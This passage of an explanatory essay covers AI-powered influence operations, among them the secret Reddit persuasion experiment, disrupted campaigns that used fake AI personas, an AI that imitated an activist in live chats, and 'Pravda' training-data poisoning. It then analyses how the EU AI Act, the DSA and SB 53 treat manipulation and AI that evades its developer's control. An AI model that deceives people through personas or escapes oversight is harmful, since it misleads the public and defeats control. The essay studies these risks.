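The forum banned AI-written comments, and its users had not agreed to take part. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit then said it was considering legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, according to a university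 statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

Outsiders can't check the persuasion rates because the study wasn't published, and people who ask strangers to change their minds are an unusually receptive audience. The detection results are more useful, because they suggest that an account's behaviour may reveal that AI runs it even when its writing doesn't. The researchers say no user ever suspected that AI had written the comments. Yet Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a 404 Media report, says Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts.

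### Campaigns that AI companies have exposed

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a commercial operation had used Claude to run 100 invented personas on Facebook and X. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, The Hacker News (2025) reported, though that count doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Claude also made tactical decisions about how the personas should engage with other accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

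More recent reports often rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. The cases in this table come from three 2026 reports: OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*.

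| Campaign | What the operators made | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts against US data centres | Fake American personas on X | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts meant to look spontaneous | No sign of real people | 1 |
| Political content from a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and over 250 commenting accounts | Little engagement with most articles | 2 |
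| Malaysian politics, run by a Turkish company | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No spread to real communities found | 2 |
| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | Posts for its website, and Telegram channels | Few views for typical posts; 10,000–20,000 followers for most channels | Low 3 |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Material for a local radio station | Daily broadcasts and local news sites | 4 |

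Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no real engagement. The widest reach came through state media, which already had an audience. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that propagandists use AI for research, writing and translation but have gained no "breakthrough capabilities". The campaign against data centres reached too few people to explain why Americans voted against data centres in November.

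Many campaigns may fail because their accounts have few followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes six X accounts that posted messages from a single AI-written batch. One message got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The difference probably came from the accounts' existing audiences and not from the writing.

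View counts are a poor measure of some harms. In one case reported by Anthropic, an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used AI to imitate a real activist and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't realize it wasn't him. OpenAI describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that set out to harass dissidents. Its posts about Japan's prime minister got almost no views, but harassment can make a dissident feel threatened even if few other people see it.

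The companies' evidence also has a built-in bias. They often catch campaigns early, before an audience could form, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer see an operation once it goes live. The companies also can't directly monitor models that people run on their own computers, as the Chinese operation did in part. The most skilful operators are presumably the least likely to appear in these reports.

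### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that future campaigns could be far more effective. The paper, published in *Science* in 2026, is about "swarms", groups of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal. The agents vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, can work across platforms and need little human supervision.

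The argument runs through several steps, and the evidence gets thinner along the way:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI writes varied, convincing text cheaply | Observed, for example at DC Weekly |
| One operator runs hundreds of lasting personas | Observed |
| The personas coordinate and improve their messages by themselves | Partly observed; operators have automated much of the work, but people still set the goals and usually the message |
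| They enter communities and make a view seem widely held | Attempts observed, success on a large scale predicted |
| People change their opinions to match | Predicted |
| Trust in courts and elections falls so far that people accept emergency rule | Predicted |

False agreement among fake accounts can change opinions because people sensibly trust a warning more when twenty neighbours give it separately. As with the reviewers before the Minab strike, agreement means little if it all comes from one source, but people reading posts from fake accounts can't tell that it does.

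Schroeder and colleagues also describe harms that don't need the whole chain. Swarms could use just the first few steps to drive a journalist offline with tailored abuse. Campaigns may also target AI models instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that have few human visitors, apparently so that software collecting training data for language models will pick them up. This copying doesn't show how much chatbots' answers have changed as a result.

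Fake accounts can do harm even when they are exposed. If people start to expect bots everywhere, they may dismiss real strangers too and listen only to celebrities and verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues present these outcomes as conditional, and note that people may respond by relying more on professional journalism.

### Why more posts may not mean more influence

Sceptics argue that demand and attention, rather than supply, limit the spread of misinformation. People have only so much time, and long before chatbots the internet held more false claims than anyone could read. If AI produces ten times as many, they will mostly compete with one another for the same readers. Those readers are often looking to confirm what they already think.

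Schroeder and colleagues cite some of the best evidence for this view. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The organisation behind the campaign also reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but that figure doesn't show how many of them paid attention.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff were too slow and expensive to keep testing and improving their messages, and that AI removes this limit. That is plausible, but the evidence so far supports the sceptics, because nobody has publicly documented a swarm that shifted a population's opinions.

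Their case is stronger for standalone posts than for replies. The Zurich accounts needed no followers because they answered people who had asked for arguments. Accounts could also build an audience by giving helpful replies in a gardening group for months before they mentioned politics.

### What data would settle it

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know how many different real people saw a campaign, what those people believed beforehand, and whether the audience grew as the AI improved. Total views don't provide this information. A tenfold increase in posts will hardly increase the number of real readers if the sceptics are right. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, fake accounts will attract real followers, and opinions will shift in the communities those accounts join but not in similar communities without them.

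Researchers also need an estimate of the campaigns nobody has caught. Biologists have a method for this kind of problem, which they use to count animals. Two teams search for fake accounts independently. If one finds a accounts, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

a × b / m.

If one team finds 100 fake accounts, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400. Together the teams have found 160, so about 240 remain hidden. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same accounts that are easy to spot.

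### Comparing the remedies

Platforms can look for accounts that act together, without having to decide whose claims are true. The French agency's sites were easy to link because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. But AI can vary the wording and timing, and real protesters also post similar things at the same time. On a large platform, even a small error rate affects many people. If 1% of 100 million accounts are fake, a tool that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users will flag 900,000 fakes and 990,000 real users. Platforms should therefore investigate flagged accounts rather than ban them automatically.

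Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to require this kind of monitoring, with public audits. They doubt platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

Proof of personhood would require each account holder to show that they are a real and unique person. This would make it much harder to create a thousand fake accounts. But millions of internet users have no identity documents, and scanning faces or eyes creates privacy risks. Verification is riskiest for dissidents and whistleblowers. A service could verify people once and then let them post under a false name, but a dissident would have to trust that nobody could ever link that name to their identity. Verification also can't show who writes the posts, since a real person can rent out an account or let AI run it.

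Schroeder and colleagues also suggest small subscription fees. At $1 a month, 1,000 fake accounts would cost $12,000 a year. OpenAI found a Russian network's proposal for a campaign in Africa with a budget of up to $600,000 a year, and the fees would be 2% of that maximum. They might deter a spammer with a small budget but would be unlikely to deter a government.

Labels depend on detection, because covert operators won't label their own posts. A general label for AI-written text would also apply to comments that honest people used AI to translate or tidy up. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study in Taiwan and India that is separate from Wack's, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal risks. A warning that forty accounts seem to have one operator would be more useful to readers than a notice that AI wrote a comment, but a swarm could file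 false reports to get its opponents labelled.

The best first step is probably to give independent researchers access to platform data. This wouldn't itself remove fake accounts, but without it, nobody outside the companies can tell how large the problem is or whether other remedies work. The US government has been moving toward less information sharing. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that CISA, the FBI and the State Department have all cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign campaigns.

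Better access would also reduce researchers' temptation to experiment on people in secret. OpenAI has tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything to the forum. This method can't show how real users would respond to an AI, but the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask first.

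## What the EU AI Act covers and leaves out

The European Union's main law on AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), has detailed rules for infrastructure, a narrow ban on manipulation and an exemption for military weapons, but no rules on unrest. An earlier law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, requires large platforms in the EU to give independent researchers some access to their data.

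The Act sorts AI mostly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most AI alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Most duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Some fall on deployers, the organisations that use the systems, such as a water company.

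### Which infrastructure systems count

The Act's high-risk list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes AI "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a part of the Act's preamble published by ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that "directly protect the physical integrity" of infrastructure or the safety of people and property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

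*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition in July 2026. A component now counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that people use only for efficiency or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Software that doses a town's water with chlorine would count because a wrong dose can make people ill, but a tool that only helps the water company buy cheaper electricity would not. An assistant that screens requests to take power lines out of service, like the one in California, is harder to classify. Its supplier could describe it as a way to save staff time, but a city could lose power if the assistant overlooks a dangerous request.

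The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a preparatory task" for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself but must document its reasons and register the system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an infrastructure system counts as high-risk only if it meets all of several conditions. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a "narrow gateway".

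Robotaxis probably fall outside this list despite the words "road traffic". The category covers the management and operation of traffic, which fits software that runs a city's traffic lights better than software that drives one car. The cars come under EU vehicle-approval law, and most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly, though the EU intends to add requirements like the Act's to that law.

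### What the duties require

The provider of a high-risk system must:

- look for foreseeable risks and reduce them throughout the system's life
- use suitable training data, and keep technical documents and automatic logs
- make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack
- design it so that people can oversee it, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The water company, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act explicitly requires providers to help those people stay aware of automation bias.

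These duties address many of the problems in control rooms, and they are binding, unlike the American-led guidance for utilities. They also put responsibility on the company best placed to prevent a common-cause failure, the one that sells the same software to forty waterworks. But the Act doesn't explicitly require testing what happens when all forty fail together. In San Francisco, stopping was a safe state for one car but became a hazard when the fleet did it. The Act's protection against such failures therefore depends largely on whether regulators interpret "safe state" to cover the combined effect of many systems stopping at once.

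Providers of infrastructure AI also check their own compliance. On the high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. National regulators supervise infrastructure AI and can investigate, but they may not learn of a problem until after an accident.

The definition of a "serious incident", which providers must report, also has a gap. For infrastructure, it requires a disruption that is "serious and irreversible". A six-hour blackout wouldn't meet that test, because operators can reverse it. The provider would still have to report it if it killed someone or seriously harmed health or property. A near miss that an operator caught wouldn't count, although it might be the best warning regulators could get.

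### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The infrastructure duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendments that postponed them took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), just six days before the deadline. These are the main dates now:

| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
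| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for tools already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk infrastructure systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official delay for infrastructure is 16 months, but it could be much longer in practice. A company that sells its first chlorine-dosing system in November 2027 can keep selling that model to other waterworks after the deadline without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That requirement may cover a town-owned waterworks, but a private one could run the old system indefinitely.

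A significant redesign ends this exemption, so software that suppliers keep improving can lose it. But this gives suppliers a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans the sale or use of AI that manipulates people in certain harmful ways. A regulator would have to establish four things:

1. **Technique.** The system uses "subliminal techniques", which people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
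2. **Distorted behaviour.** The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. **A different decision.** This causes them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
4. **Significant harm.** The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else.

Suppose a political party runs a chatbot that openly campaigns for it. The party tells the chatbot to offer as many facts as possible, and 30% of its claims are false, the share researchers estimated for the most persuasive chatbots in the British trials. A voter believes the claims and switches to the party.

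The claims mislead the voter, but it isn't clear that anybody purposefully used deception, because the party asked for facts. The case would be stronger if the party's staff knew the error rate and left the chatbot running.

False claims can make a decision less informed. But in the trials, inaccurate claims didn't seem more persuasive than accurate ones, so the party could argue that the voter would have switched anyway. The ballot is also secret, and a randomised trial could show that the chatbot changed some votes but couldn't identify the voters who switched because of it.

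Harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. The preamble mentions harm to health or financial interests "in particular", so other kinds may count. But voting for a different party isn't obviously a harm, and a regulator who treated it as one would come close to ruling that the voter had chosen wrongly.

Other uses of a chatbot fit the ban better:

| Condition | Party chatbot with false facts | Secret bots that give voters the wrong polling date | Chatbot that invents a crime to send a crowd to a hotel |
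|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive technique | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Less informed decision | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Different decision | Hard to prove | Likely if people miss the vote | Hard to prove for each person |
| Significant harm | Doubtful | Arguable | Yes, if violence is likely |

The last column shows that the ban could apply to some causes of unrest, because the person harmed needn't be the person the AI deceived. According to the preamble, nobody has to intend significant harm, and harm can build up over time. But the ban still doesn't cover most of the political persuasion in the chatbot experiments.

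*EU AI Act prohibited practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans by early 2026, a year after they took effect. It describes enforcement as scattered among many authorities. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding. Companies therefore have little guidance on where persuasion becomes manipulation.

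In 2026 the EU banned AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. This ban is easier to test than the one on manipulation because regulators don't have to prove that a particular image harmed someone. If a tool isn't intended for such images, they can check whether it foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for manipulation would be easier to enforce than the current one, although unfair arguments are much harder to recognise than fake nudes.

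### Disclosure and the Code of Practice

Providers must now design chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies whether or not a chatbot causes harm, so it covers the party's chatbot from the first message. It also makes undisclosed AI personas unlawful in principle.

The rule doesn't require the chatbot to name its sponsor. A separate EU regulation requires political adverts to show who paid for them, and it may well cover a party's chatbot.

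The Act treats persuasion by the most capable general-purpose models differently. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by its effects on public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do this. According to Chin, it names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

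This is probably the Act's most useful part for what the persuasion trials studied. A developer has to examine whether its model could manipulate large numbers of people, even if no one has proved that it harmed a voter. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the legal duty in some other way.

Smaller models are a bigger gap. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A common estimate for the number of operations is

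6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the British trials, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet with extra software to choose its replies, it was about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

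Standard tests also reveal little about manipulation. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used an AI judge to sort 194,955 questions from six common test sets by the abilities and tendencies that the Code lists for developers to assess, including the capacity to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive". On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether models make things up and 31.2% tested whether they perform reliably. The remaining share, about 7%, covered everything else on the list, including manipulation.

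Developers can still measure persuasion, but a fixed list of questions is the wrong way to do it. Google DeepMind tested manipulative tactics in live conversations with thousands of people. Such trials are slower and more expensive than the usual tests, and a company that relies on the usual tests and their scores instead could miss the risk entirely.

### Military weapons and police systems

The Act doesn't apply to AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It therefore doesn't cover the drones in Ukraine or targeting software like the Pentagon's Maven, and wouldn't cover them even if a European army used them.

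The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for excluding military and national security uses. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for the use of lethal force. The first is a real legal limit on what the EU can do. The second would be more convincing if the treaty talks in Geneva had produced binding rules on autonomous weapons.

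The exemption depends on the purpose of the system and not on who makes or owns it. For software that recognises people and vehicles from a drone, this has the following results:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells it only to armies | No |
| A company sells it to armies and police forces | Yes, but not to the armies' own use |
| Police borrow an army drone to search for a suspect | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |
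| An army buys software made for farmers and puts it on an armed drone | Not to the army's use |

Not every AI system the Act covers faces strict duties. The Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent threat to life. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling. Its list of high-risk police uses includes evaluating evidence and assessing suspects, but doesn't mention weapons. An armed police robot that picked out anyone who seemed to be holding a gun might therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties, unless it fell into another high-risk category.

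Some lawyers think the exemption is too broad. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* cites a 2020 ruling in which the EU's top court limited the national security exception to government activity that involves no private company. The Act's exemption also covers private companies. Governments could reply that modern armies depend on contractors, so regulating the contractor would amount to regulating the army. That argument is fair for a missile maker but weaker for a data company that a government hires to watch its own citizens.

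The exemption also limits the ban on manipulation, because the Act's general exceptions apply to the prohibited practices (DLA Piper, 2025). If an EU country's military ran thousands of fake voters abroad, it could argue that the ban didn't apply because they served national security.

### Unrest and the Digital Services Act

The Act has no category for social unrest. Software that runs a port's cranes could meet every requirement and still put the drivers out of work. The high-risk list covers AI that helps employers hire, promote or dismiss people, but not AI that replaces workers. The preamble leaves labour law to other legislation and preserves the right to strike.

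The DSA partly fills the gap for unrest that spreads through social media. At least once a year, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that come from their design, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security". They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, for example by changing how they rank posts, and pay for independent audits.

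The DSA addresses the problems in the English riots better than the AI Act does, although neither applies in Britain. The AI Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so it may not cover a simple trend list that repeats a false name. The DSA covers a platform's algorithms whether or not they use machine learning. It also lets regulators examine how a platform promotes lawful posts, whereas Britain's Online Safety Act, for adult users, mostly deals with illegal ones.

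Enforcing the DSA has taken much longer than a riot lasts. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued the first fine under the DSA two years later, for €120 million. The decision concerned X's misleading "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, and didn't find that X had mishandled a risk to public security. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation to X's recommender system.

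The Commission also opened a case against TikTok in December 2024 about risks to elections, shortly after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election.

These cases can change how a platform works before the next crisis, but they are too slow to stop a rumour as it starts to spread. The DSA also mostly excludes closed groups on messaging apps, because it covers services that spread content to the public.

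When a large platform contains an AI system, both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) can apply. The 2026 amendments make the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point and give the Commission's AI Office power over the AI system. That should avoid duplicate work. But officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, so the company can slow a case down.

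### California's narrower definition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Harm of the required size counts only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

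This covers an AI that attacks a power grid by itself and causes enough damage. It leaves out chlorine-dosing software that makes a whole city ill by mistake, because the software wouldn't have done any of the three things. Some killings by machines could count, but most drones run small recognition programs rather than the very large models that SB 53 regulates. The strike in Minab killed about three times the threshold number of people, but as far as anyone knows, people approved the target.

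SB 53 doesn't cover unrest or manipulation as such. A chatbot that swings an election kills nobody and destroys no property, and riots rarely reach the threshold, even if someone could trace them to a model. The European laws cover more of these harms, but less firmly:

| Harm | AI Act | DSA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | Detailed duties from December 2027 | No specific duties | Very large attacks by a model, not ordinary faults |
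| Lethal weapons | Military use exempt | Not covered | Rare cases |
| Unrest | No category | Risks from very large platforms | Not covered as such |
| Mass manipulation | Narrow ban, disclosure, duties for the largest models | Risks from very large platforms | Not covered as such |

### Objections from both sides

Critics who think the AI Act is too weak can point to its vague tests as well as its gaps. A regulator has to decide what "appreciably", "materially" and "significant" mean before it can stop a manipulative chatbot. But exact numbers have drawbacks too. Under SB 53, an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage falls short of the definition, and nobody has a sensible number for damage to an election. Courts can clarify vague words over time, but only if regulators bring cases.

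Companies object to the cost, and EU lawmakers have partly agreed with them. In the 2026 amendments, they acknowledged "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" and blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. There was good reason to postpone the duties, because a small supplier would otherwise have had to prove that its software was robust before anyone had agreed how to measure robustness.

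The lawmakers also wrote that the changes would not reduce the level of protection. That is harder to accept, because for 16 months waterworks can install AI that doesn't have to meet the duties, and some of it can stay in use for years afterwards. The amendments also weakened a general rule on training. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must support that understanding. Utilities will still need competent people to oversee high-risk systems once those duties begin.

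The free speech objection is mostly aimed at the DSA. American officials have accused the EU of using it to censor American platforms, and in December 2025 the US barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the law, from entering the country. The EU's defenders reply that the DSA doesn't make any lawful post illegal, and that a platform can reduce a risk by changing how it ranks posts or adding information instead of deleting posts.

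That reply is correct about the text, but it doesn't remove the worry. A platform that faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover may hide a heated but lawful argument about immigration rather than defend its decision to promote it. The term "civic discourse" is also broad enough for an official to see a risk in almost any angry debate. Regulators could reduce this danger by examining how a platform's design spreads all posts rather than judging individual opinions.

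The same problem makes the AI Act's ban on manipulation hard to strengthen. If the EU dropped the requirement of significant harm, the ban would cover many more political chatbots, but regulators would have to decide which arguments had unfairly changed people's minds. It would be less dangerous to political debate to keep the harm requirement for arguments and put more effort into disclosure and persuasion tests before release. Officials can check whether a chatbot identified itself as AI, or whether a company ran the tests, without judging whether the chatbot's arguments were fair.
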